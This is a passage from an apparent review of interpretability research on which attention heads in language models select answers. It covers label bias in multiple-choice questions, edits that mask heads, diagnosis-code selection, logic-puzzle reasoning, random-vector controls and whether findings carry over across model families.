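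The team also found heads that attend more to A than to the correct label. They swapped the two attention weights, which again requires knowing the answer. In the 355-million-parameter model, this corrected over 90 per cent of the errors on one two-option task but less than 2 per cent on the commonsense questions. In the largest model, it corrected few errors on any task. They concluded that the MLPs matter more than the heads, which play a supporting role.

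This is compatible with the Llama results. Yang and colleagues studied sensitivity to symbol sets and focused on heads, so they could not have shown that heads matter more than MLPs. Llama 2 7B can also partly do the task, whereas GPT-2 mostly can't.

The GPT-2 edit had side effects, which Li and Gao describe as real but not serious. They tested the edited models on the ordinary form of two tasks that GPT-2 normally does well. The models scored 79 to 91 per cent on choosing the right name in a sentence and 96 to 98.5 per cent on comparing years.

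### Masking heads in newer models

*UniBias* (2024) introduces a method for finding and removing biased heads and MLP vectors, and reports better results than earlier methods on 12 datasets. Zheng and colleagues later tested it on three newer models. The table gives accuracy and consistency across option orders, in per cent, before and after masking. TinyMMLU is a small selection of MMLU questions, and RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses.

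| Model | TinyMMLU accuracy | TinyMMLU consistency | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.2 → 61.1 | 68.9 → 76.5 | 60.5 → 68.4 | 31.5 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.4 → 71.3 | 79.6 → 81.0 | 79.3 → 66.6 | 73.8 → 45.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.5 → 81.0 | 86.0 → 89.3 | 85.4 → 85.7 | 84.3 → 85.9 |

Masking helped all three models on four-option questions, but it made Qwen3 8B much worse at comparing two responses. The masked components evidently did something useful in that task, or removing them disrupted later layers. The team was testing a method that competes with its own, so an independent test would be more convincing.

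Their own method retrains the model and rewards it for choosing the same content whatever order the options are in. It raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy to 73.2 per cent on TinyMMLU and 84.4 per cent on RewardBench, without the loss that masking caused. Retraining takes far more computation than switching off a few heads.

Other researchers edit smaller parts of the network. *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes individual parameters that contribute to the bias, and reports higher accuracy and less bias in three models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studies reward models, which score answers for use in training other models. Removing a single direction from the reward models' internal vectors significantly reduced position bias in three of them.

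### Are the biased heads also the selecting heads?

Some heads probably both favour particular labels and help select the answer. L18H31 attends to the labels, most strongly to the predicted one, much as Chinchilla's correct letter heads do. In Olmo, some components always favour A but favour it more when A is the answer.

Suppose that one such head adds 2.0 to A's lead over B when A is correct and 0.5 when B is correct. Its average contribution is 1.25, which is pure bias, and the variation of 0.75 around that average carries the answer:

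| Edit to the head | A's lead when A is correct | A's lead when B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Replaced with its average | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Average subtracted | +0.75 | −0.75 |

Subtracting the head's average output removes its bias but keeps its information about the answer. Setting the output to zero removes both, and replacing it with the average is worse because it keeps only the bias. The ablations by Yang and colleagues fit this pattern, since zeroing the 32 heads gave higher accuracy than replacing their outputs with the averages in 10 of 12 tests.

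Zeroing them also reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were A–D, so Llama 2 7B doesn't depend heavily on this group. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, by contrast, fell almost to chance when Tulchinskii and colleagues zeroed its select-and-copy heads. The two results are hard to compare because Llama 2 7B started only about 12 points above chance on MMLU, so its accuracy had much less room to fall.

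In Llama 2 7B, heads that depend less on the labels may select the content. The model's best select-and-copy heads lose accuracy when the options are labelled with other symbols, but Tulchinskii and colleagues found one head, L12H0, that remained stable. L12H0 comes before the layers where the symbol-sensitive heads are concentrated. If a head like L12H0 selects the content and later heads fetch the label, unfamiliar symbols could disrupt only the second step. Nobody has yet tested this by patching both sets of heads in the same model.

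If the two groups overlap, masking heads is risky even when it lowers a bias score, because a model that has lost its answer signal can also look unbiased. Subtracting each head's average contribution to the letters would be safer, but it might achieve no more than PriDe's fixed correction to the output, which needs no access to the heads. To justify editing heads, researchers would have to show that doing so also lowers the flip rate without making the model consistently choose the same wrong option on more questions.

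## Selecting heads in step-by-step reasoning and large answer sets

In most of the experiments so far, a model read a few options and immediately output one letter. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some tasks have thousands of possible answers. Small groups of heads still have large effects on the choice in both settings. But when a model has to write hundreds of tokens, removing a head can ruin the answer only because the model can no longer write coherently, which makes it harder to tell which heads select the answer.

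### Choosing among 5,651 diagnosis codes

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt lists all 5,651 codes with their descriptions, and the model reasons in text about which ones apply. It writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each part of the choice comes down to a single token, as in a lettered question. Saha Roy separated three kinds of decision:

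| Decision | In the code N18.9 | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | The letter N, which stands for a broad clinical area | 2,064 |
| Character | Each later character | 7,688 |
| Contrastive | The 9, if the reasoning has already mentioned N18.1 | 3,855 |

The model's preference for the character it wrote is that character's logit minus a combined score for its competitors:

$$\text{margin} = z_{\text{written}} - \log\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{competitors}} e^{z_c}$$

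Saha Roy first used mean ablation on selected heads and measured how much of the margin disappeared. In a second test, Saha Roy copied the heads' outputs into another patient's summary, at a point where the model had written a different character, and measured how much of the original preference returned. The model has 1,600 heads, and these are the median results:

| Test | Heads | Chapter | Character | Contrastive |
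|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share lost on removal | Top 8 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| | Top 40 | 1.24 | 1.61 | 0.86 |
| | Random 40 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Share restored by copying | Top 8 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Top 40 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| | Random 40 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A loss above 1 means that the preference reversed. The same heads outperformed random ones on nearly every summary. They carry the model's choice whether or not it is correct, and it was often wrong. The model's codes had a micro-F1 score of only 0.168, where 1 is perfect and both missed and false codes lower the score.

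At positions in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, the same procedure still identified 309 heads as helping a randomly chosen letter and 282 as opposing it. Saha Roy therefore corrected the ranking by subtracting each head's effect at those positions from its effect on real decisions.

Head L39H38 ranked first for all three kinds of decision. Others were more specialised, such as L26H36 for chapters and L30H11 for contrastive decisions. L26H36 and L28H21 attend strongly to the listed codes in the chosen chapter, while L39H38 mostly attends to the model's own reasoning. L30H11 gives 33 per cent of its attention to earlier mentions of the similar code and 13 per cent to earlier mentions of the code it is helping to write.

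Saha Roy then tested these roles by blocking the heads from attending to those tokens. This removed the whole effect of L30H11 and 70 per cent of the effect of L28H21, while blocking comparable other tokens removed none. Both heads therefore depend on information from those tokens. It is less clear what information L30H11 uses from the earlier code. Replacing that code with filler text or with a different code lowered the margin, with no detectable difference between the two replacements, so the head may not be comparing two particular codes.

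To test whether the model chooses the chapter earlier, Saha Roy cut off the reasoning at various earlier points and added a short phrase that made the model name a code immediately. In 36 per cent of cases, the model could already name the chapter partway through the reasoning that followed the previous code, typically about seven tokens before it wrote the letter. A different group of heads, mostly in layers 12 to 23 of 40, makes this possible. Disabling the top 16 of them over the preceding 64 tokens eliminated the preference in the forced answer.

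But when the original reasoning stayed in place, the same intervention reduced the preference at the real letter by only 23 per cent as much. This resembles the early winner signal that Wong and colleagues found in lettered questions, which also had little effect on the answer. In the coding task, the written reasoning provides an obvious second route to the answer, because later heads can read it.

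Saha Roy also trained smaller models to match the larger model's attention at these decisions. In SmolLM3-3B, the top heads restored 42 per cent of the contrastive preference before training, about 48 to 53 per cent after ordinary training on the larger model's reasoning, and 77 per cent after training that also matched attention. Matching attention therefore made the model rely more on a few identifiable heads, but Saha Roy detected no difference in coding performance between the two kinds of training.

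### Reading a rule and choosing it

A model that reasons step by step has to choose what to do next. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied this choice with small logic puzzles in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*. A puzzle might state that K is true and that K implies R. The model writes each step in a fixed format, naming the premise, the rule and the conclusion.

The team first looked for tokens to which the models gave a probability below 0.8. Most of these were choices of a premise, choices of a rule, or decisions about whether to add another premise. The team then applied activation patching to one head at a time, using pairs of prompts in which a changed fact or rule called for a different choice.

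The researchers patched each head in one of two places. Heads that mattered at the changed fact or rule were "reading" heads, and those that mattered at the token just before the choice were "decision" heads. The names are based on where patching had an effect, not on attention maps. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models, the reading heads were in earlier layers than the decision heads.

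That order is partly inevitable, because information at a rule's position can affect a later choice only if a later attention layer moves it there. Heads in the last layer therefore can't be reading heads in this sense. The path-patching results are more informative because they link particular heads. In Llama, for example, information about a rule's condition passes from L11H12 to L19H12.

A few heads strongly affect which rule the model chooses. The strongest one in Llama raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. The largest effects in the Qwen models were above 12 points.

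L17H24 takes part in several kinds of decision in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the decision head that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B has the same number. The two models are closely related, but the match may be a coincidence. Nguyen and colleagues selected at most 20 decision heads, and a random selection of 20 from all 1,024 heads would include L17H24 about 2 per cent of the time. The chance is higher if decision heads tend to be in the middle layers. Testing the head on both tasks in one model would show whether it plays the same role in each.

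The team also set the outputs of selected heads to zero throughout the prompt and the answer. Removing all the reading and decision heads for the three choices, about 3 per cent of the model, reduced accuracy on individual steps almost to zero. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. On two established logic tests, with two and three possible answers, Phi-4 did no better than guessing, scoring 44.6 and 29.2 per cent. It still wrote in the expected format, which suggests that it needed these heads more for choosing the steps than for producing the text.

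The heads aren't specific to logic, however. Removing all three groups also lowered MMLU scores much more than removing random heads did. Removing just one group lowered them about as much as the random removal, even though each group contained only a third as many heads.

### What random activations select

Both studies found important heads around the middle of the network, as most multiple-choice studies have. A control in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) makes this pattern less informative than it seems.

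They gave Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small model with 336 heads, 32 arithmetic word problems. The model solved 66 per cent of them when the prompt included a worked example with reasoning, and 31 per cent when the example gave only an answer. The team copied head outputs from each token of the reasoning into the direct-answer run, just after the words "The answer is". No single head had much effect, so they grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, took the top three heads for each group and patched all of these heads at once, about 12 per problem.

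This moved the model's output closer to what it produced after reasoning. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two fell from 0.39 to 0.24, on a scale where the maximum is 0.69. As a control, the team repeated the search with random vectors in place of the real head outputs. The divergence was then 0.40, so random vectors did not reproduce the effect. But the heads that this search selected were still mostly in the middle layers:

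| Source of the patched vectors | Early layers (0–7) | Middle layers (8–15) | Late layers (16–23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on the same problem | 4–5% | 70–71% | 25–26% |
| Reasoning on another problem | 2–3% | 75–76% | 22% |
| Random vectors | 22–25% | 60–64% | 13–15% |

The ranges cover two ways of ranking the heads. If the search selected heads evenly across the network, each column would be about 33 per cent. Random vectors contain no information about the problem, so there must be another reason why most of the heads selected with them are in the middle layers. Perhaps the output is more sensitive to disturbances there. Using real reasoning activations raises the middle-layer share by only 6 to 16 percentage points.

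A majority of selected heads in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers select answers. To support that claim, a study needs to show that its heads are more concentrated there than heads found with random vectors. The control gives less reason to doubt the effects of particular heads. A random vector would rarely restore one specific answer, and when Sun and colleagues steered decision heads along random directions, the answers hardly changed.

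The specific heads selected are more informative than their layers. The two rankings based on reasoning from the same problem shared about nine of their 12 heads, while the sets found with reasoning and with random vectors shared only about two. Two unrelated sets of 12 would share fewer than 0.5 heads on average, so some heads seem to respond strongly to almost any change. The comparison also slightly favours the real activations, because the team averaged the effects of these activations over several tokens but drew only one random vector per head.

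Setting the selected heads to zero while the model reasoned cut its accuracy from 66 per cent to zero. Zeroing heads chosen by the same ranking, but with random vectors, left accuracy at 12.5 per cent, which is only four more problems solved. Zeroing heads chosen entirely at random left it at 37.5 per cent.

The errors suggest that the selected heads contribute to more than reasoning. Without them, the model repeated one calculation without ever reaching an answer, or mixed characters from the worked example into the new problem. It also solved far fewer bare equations correctly. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning in several ways, including keeping the text coherent.

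### Maths that depends on the last layer

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one head at a time from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, the last of its 36 layers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by about 60 percentage points when they removed certain heads, which they call reasoning heads. Removing most of the others had little or no effect.

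| Study | Model | Heads | Relative depth | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha Roy | Qwen3-14B | 24 of the top 40 for chapters | 0.60–0.78 | Copying and removal |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Main heads for rules and premises | 0.53–0.56 and 0.88–0.94 | Copying and removal |
| Dura and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 70–76% of selected heads | 0.33–0.63 | Copying and removal |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | A few heads in layer 35 | 0.97 | Removal only |

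A head in the last layer can't pass an intermediate result to another head while the model is computing the same token, so it can affect only the token that the model is about to print. It may still be essential, because the model has to print every token of its solution correctly enough to continue. Suppose that removing a head causes a fatal mistake on 1 per cent of tokens. A one-letter answer would be free of fatal mistakes 99 per cent of the time, but a 200-token solution would be free of them only 13 per cent of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$).

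Song and colleagues don't report whether Qwen3-8B could still write ordinary text without these heads, so the drop doesn't show that the heads are specific to reasoning. Their MMLU results also suggest that having to generate an answer affects which layers the model needs. Removing a layer did serious damage only near the start of the network when they compared the probabilities of the listed answers, but the model also depended on middle and later layers when it had to generate its answer to the same questions.

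The first of those results complicates research on answer-selection heads, because removing a whole middle layer also removes any selecting heads in it. The model may have such heads in several layers, or later layers may compensate. Tulchinskii and colleagues did much more damage by removing many select-and-copy heads together, which would fit either explanation.

Not all reasoning models depend so heavily on a few late heads. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, removing the most important head in each layer lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. A drop of 0.8 points would be only about ten problems on the full GSM8K test set, and some of the 32 heads in a layer could show a drop that large by chance. The comparison with Qwen is also imperfect, because layer 30 is the second-to-last layer if the numbering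 starts from zero.

### Selecting an answer or keeping the text going

In the diagnosis-code study, removal alone could not distinguish the heads that carried the choice from those the model only needed to work normally. Removing the 100 top-ranked heads for the chapter decision eliminated 1.60 times the original margin, and removing the 100 lowest-ranked heads eliminated 1.57 times. But when Saha Roy copied each group's outputs into another patient's summary, the top group restored 96 per cent of the original preference, while the bottom group pushed the model further away from it.

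Song and colleagues tested heads only by removing them, so their late heads might belong to either category. L39H38 in Qwen3-14B shows that a last-layer head can be among those that carry a choice. It attends mainly to the model's earlier reasoning, so it may help to copy a conclusion from it into the answer. The critical heads in Qwen3-8B might do the same with numbers. If so, the middle-layer and late-layer results would be compatible, because earlier heads would determine the choice and later ones would help to output it, as seems to happen in Olmo.

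Neither attention weights nor the QK-scores that Obozov and colleagues measured after step-by-step reasoning can show whether the layer-35 heads select or copy the result or only keep the text coherent. A better test would copy the outputs of these heads from one maths problem into another, just before the model prints a number. If the heads select or copy the result, the model should print the first problem's number; otherwise, it should still print the second's.

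## Which findings carry over to other models and tasks

Heads with the same number in two unrelated models needn't have anything in common. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so renumbering the heads together with their weights doesn't change the model's behaviour. Two models that start training from different random weights can therefore develop the same function in different heads. For example, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) examines three small models that each have exactly one head that attends almost purely to the previous token. This head is L6H9 in one model, L3H2 in another and L5H2 in the third.

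A finding about answer-selection heads may carry over to another model if that model has a head with a similar depth, role or output geometry, or if the same edit works there. A match in one respect doesn't guarantee a match in the others.

### Similar depths, different roles

| Model | Layers | Key head or layer | Relative depth | Where it attends | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 80 | L24H18 | 0.30 | End of the correct option's content | Path patching into later queries |
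| Chinchilla 70B | 80 | L40H62 | 0.50 | Label of the correct option | Direct effect, attention patching |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | L18H31 | 0.56 | Option labels, mostly the predicted one | Path patching between symbol sets |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | L17H24 | 0.53 | Line break after an option | Restoring clean outputs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Select-and-copy heads, layers 12–21 | 0.38–0.66 | Line break after an option | Accuracy of QK-scores, group removal |
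| Olmo 0724 7B | 32 | One head in layer 24 | 0.75 | Not reported | Patching between option orders |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | L18H19 | 0.56 | Line break after an option | Restoring clean outputs |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | L29H11 | 0.60 | Line break after an option | Restoring clean outputs |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | L24H29, L24H31 | 0.67 | Line break after an option | Restoring clean outputs |
| Qwen3 14B, after reasoning | 40 | L39H38 | 0.98 | The model's own reasoning | Copying between patients |

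Differences in layer numbering hardly affect these figures. Wiegreffe et al. and Sun et al. count layers from 0, so Gemma's last layer is 47. In their formula for Chinchilla, Lieberum et al. number the layers from 1 to 80.

The decision heads in the four model families all have a relative depth between 0.53 and 0.67. If $n$ depths were random and evenly spread over the network, the probability that they would all fall within a range of width $r$ is

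$$P = n\,r^{\,n-1} - (n-1)\,r^{\,n}$$

If the heads' relative depths were random, the probability that all four families would fall within a range of 0.136 would be just under 1 per cent. But Dura and colleagues found that patching tends to select middle-layer heads even when the patched vectors are random. If the heads could only come from the middle half of the network, the probability would be about 6 per cent. The agreement in depth is therefore suggestive but not strong evidence.

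Depth is also a poor guide to what a head does, so matching heads across these models by depth alone would pair heads with different roles. The decision heads are closest in depth to Chinchilla's L40H62, but their attention is more like that of L24H18, a content gatherer much earlier in the network.

Middle layers may also choose the answer, and late layers raise its letter's score, in other models. In Llama 3 8B, the heads ranked second and third in the persuasion study are L30H27 and L31H1, in the last two layers. Gemma also has several important heads in layers 42 to 45. These heads are in similar positions to the late heads in Olmo that raise the chosen letter's score, but position alone can't show that they do the same thing.

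### Two generations of Olmo, two versions of Llama

The key layer can vary within one model family. The three 7-billion-parameter Olmo models in these studies all have 32 layers, but the key layer was 21 in the early Olmo 7B SFT, 24 in Olmo 0724 and 18 in OLMo 2.

Some of this variation may come from differences between the tests. Wiegreffe and colleagues reordered the options in prompts with solved examples, while Sun and colleagues changed the persuasive text in prompts without solved examples. The choice of prompts can change the decisive layer even within one model. In Olmo 0724, that layer was 29 instead of 24 when Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the correct answer in the same position and patched from a prompt with options labelled A to D into one with options labelled 1 to 4. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's position and layer 29 encodes the label at that position.

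However, a head like OLMo 2's L18H19, which copies an option's identity, should also respond when two options swap places. In Olmo 0724, patching attention before layer 22 had no effect in that test, so the older model probably has no equivalent head at layer 18, unless the solved examples changed where the model makes its choice. Running both tests on both models would settle this.

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 look more alike. L17H24 in Llama 3 8B may match the head with the same number in the logic puzzles of Nguyen and colleagues. Layer 17 is also where the label swaps by Chen and colleagues began to matter in Llama 3.1 8B, and it is within the range of that model's select-and-copy heads. None of this shows that L17H24 selects lettered answers in Llama 3.1.

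### New evidence instead of persuasion

To find out whether the decision heads also respond to good reasons to change an answer, Sun and colleagues used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which pairs an ambiguous passage with a longer version that resolves the question. Each question has three options, one of which says that the answer is unknown. For instance, a passage might mention a nurse and a pilot at an airport, and the question might be who forgot a passport. The "unknown" option is correct until the longer version adds that the pilot went home to fetch a passport, which makes the pilot the right answer.

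For each model, the team chose 500 pairs, from 11 categories, in which the model answered both versions correctly. They copied one head's output at the final token from the informative run into the ambiguous run and recorded whether the answer changed to the one the evidence supports. They did this for every head in all four models, almost two million patches in total.

| Model | Head | Rank among all heads | Gain in probability (points) | Change in logit margin | Answers changed |
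|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | L17H24 | 1 | 41.0 | 4.64 | 44.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | L29H11 | 1 | 47.3 | 11.03 | 47.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | L18H18 | 1 | 44.1 | 4.40 | 61.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | L18H19 | 2 | 30.5 | 3.05 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H29 | 1 | 6.3 | 11.29 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H31 | 3 | 1.9 | 8.72 | 1.4% |

The team had identified all of these heads except L18H18 as decision heads in the persuasion experiments. The heads' high ranks on BBQ are good evidence that persuasion acts on heads the models also use for ordinary updates.

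OLMo's new top head, L18H18, had ranked second under persuasion. Similarly, Gemma's L28H6 ranked second on the factual questions and then overtook L29H11 on the web task. In both models, the new top head was in the same layer as the old one or an adjacent layer. A small group of nearby heads may select the answer together, with each head's contribution depending on the task.

Qwen's low percentages partly reflect how confident the model was. On the ambiguous passages, the logit of the supported answer averaged 22.8 below that of the "unknown" option. Patching L24H29 reduced this gap to 11.5, a larger change in logits than in Llama, but usually not enough to change the answer.

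The BBQ test also patched Qwen's two heads only one at a time. On the persuasive factual prompts, restoring L24H29 raised the probability of the correct answer by 28 points and restoring L24H31 raised it by 36, but restoring both raised it by 80. On the web task, the increases were 14, 10 and 48 points. In both cases the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, so the BBQ results of 6.0 and 1.4 per cent probably understate the pair's effect on that test.

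The percentages aren't directly comparable between models, because each model had its own set of questions. Only 136 pairs were common to all four. The team screened 1,776 pairs to find 500 that OLMo answered correctly in both versions, but needed to screen only 581 for Gemma. OLMo's results therefore describe the minority of questions it handled well.

All the tasks in this comparison also end with a single letter, so the shared heads in the BBQ test might be specific to choosing from a lettered list. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes the same problem in its own experiments. Heads selected on symbolic prompts also had effects on natural-language prompts, but both tasks required a yes or no, so the experiments couldn't distinguish heads that combine evidence from heads that process the answer.

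### Copying an answer or copying a computation

A patch that changes a model's answer may transfer only the answer, not the computation behind it. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether heads that matter for a computation can carry it into another prompt. It used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on tasks that included arithmetic, comparisons and dates.

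One case in Qwen shows why controls matter. Removing five heads badly damaged its arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's output from other prompts into one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21 when the output came from an addition prompt, but by 1.34 when it came from another subtraction prompt. The head had therefore carried general information about its prompt rather than an instruction to add.

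Quirke ran the full transfer test in about eight of 15 combinations of model and task, and none showed a clean transfer. The experiments didn't include lettered questions, but a similar control would make the BBQ result more informative. A researcher could copy L17H24's output from an unrelated question whose correct answer is also B. If this moved the model to B equally well, the head would be carrying "option B" and nothing about the evidence. We would expect this result if L17H24 copies the identity of the option it attends to, so it would support the head's proposed role.

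### The shape of the output and edits to the heads

The outputs of the decision heads have a similar geometry in all four model families. Sun and colleagues found that each head's outputs form four clusters, one for each chosen option, near the corners of a tetrahedron. On factual questions, three directions accounted for 70 to 85 per cent of the variance. Finding three directions is unsurprising with four options, as it was for Chinchilla's keys.

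A patching test gives better evidence. Restoring only those three directions in L17H24 raised the probability of the correct answer by 50 points, compared with 47 for restoring the whole output. In Gemma, the three directions raised it by 80 points and the whole output by 66. Restoring everything except the three directions changed the probability by less than one point in every model on these questions. So in each family, only a small subspace of the output affects the choice, although OLMo's clusters are looser than Llama's.

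The tetrahedron formed by the clusters in the decision heads differs from the one in Chinchilla's keys. The clusters encode which option each head has copied, while the keys of L40H62 help determine where that head attends. Similar shapes can appear at both steps because each must distinguish four options. On BBQ, which has three options, a triangle would be enough.

An edit to a head's weights can't transfer directly to another model, because each model's residual stream has its own directions. Sun and colleagues trained a separate rank-2 correction for each model, and separate ones for the factual and web tasks. Their method did carry over, improving resistance to persuasion in all four model families. Masking biased heads carried over less well, since it helped Llama 3.1 8B but harmed Qwen3 8B when the task was to compare two responses.

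### Heads can change while the algorithm stays the same

Even within one model, a head can lose its function during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits in the Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete a sentence with the right name, as in the GPT-2 example of backup heads.

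In the 160-million-parameter model, attention head L4H6 began to copy the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. L5H9, which helped continue sequences, lost that function late in training just as L11H0 gained it. Yet the model's overall method for choosing the name stayed stable. At each checkpoint, researchers measured how much of the effect passed through each step of the proposed circuit. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that directly affect the answer.

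The method was also similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest, unlike the others, had no heads for detecting repeated names. One type of head, which lowers the scores of repeated words, reduced performance on this task in GPT-2 but improved it in Pythia.

These results make the differences between Olmo versions less surprising, but they come from simple tasks and one family of models, all trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

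*From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports how attention heads in OLMo 2 7B changed over a longer training run. The direct contribution of heads that favoured copying an answer from the prompt was highest after 9 billion tokens and had fallen by more than 85 per cent by 336 billion. These heads remained active, however, since silencing them had as large an effect at 1,049 billion tokens as at 168 billion.

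The same study checked how much the selection of heads depends on the questions. It selected five correct-answer heads in each of six models, once with each of two question sets. In five models, at least four of the five heads were the same both times. In OLMo 2 13B, only three were. Two studies of the same model could therefore differ by one or two heads because they used different questions.

### From one task to another

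Some heads take part in several tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that about 78 per cent of the heads in a GPT-2 circuit for choosing a name also belonged to the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Both tasks require the model to pick one item from several in the prompt, so this is a fairly favourable case for reuse.

How well heads carry over to other tasks may depend on what they do. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads that help a model recognise a task from heads that help it learn which answer goes with which input. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, but the learning heads varied substantially.

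In three Llama models, removing the top 3 per cent of recognition heads identified using film reviews reduced accuracy almost to zero on three other datasets. Accuracy fell less on two more datasets, and less overall in two Qwen models. Heads that make a model answer with any letter probably resemble the recognition heads. Answer-selection heads determine which letter the model gives, so they may be more like the group that varied.

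### Base models and instruction tuning

All four models in the persuasion study were instruction-tuned, so its results don't show whether L17H24 was already a decision head in the base version of Llama 3. Base models can have selecting heads, though, since the base Llama 3.1 8B relied heavily on its select-and-copy heads.

Fine-tuning may strengthen such heads instead of creating them. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues, which concluded that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms, though for a different task, tracking entities in a text. But the select-and-copy heads stood out less from random heads in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B than in the base model, perhaps because tuning added other routes to the answer or made the model more sensitive to losing heads. Patching the same heads in both versions, on questions that both answer correctly, would help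 distinguish these explanations.

### Which models and questions are missing

The most detailed causal evidence comes from open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues traced heads in Chinchilla, which is much larger, but they studied only that model and tested it mostly on six exam subjects. Tulchinskii and colleagues scored heads in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Sharma and colleagues intervened on heads in Llama 3.3 70B, though mostly on lists without letter labels. The analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku covers a closed model, but it describes attention through features instead of ranking individual heads. These studies give no direct evidence about the closed models released in 2026.

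The persuasion experiments also used a narrower set of questions than the number of prompts suggests. Sun and colleagues kept only the 131 of 489 factual questions that all four models answered correctly without persuasion, and they required the chosen option to lead every other option by at least 10 percentage points, both before and after persuasion. After all the filters, Gemma had 142 prompts from only 40 questions. Different heads could matter when a model is unsure between two options.

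Most of the questions had four options and a one-letter reply. It is unclear whether one head could still select the answer from ten options. Sun and colleagues also leave open whether the same heads matter when a model answers in its own words. A head that copies only the letter C would be of little use for such answers, but a head that copies "third option" could still help if a later head used it to find that option's text, such as "yellow".
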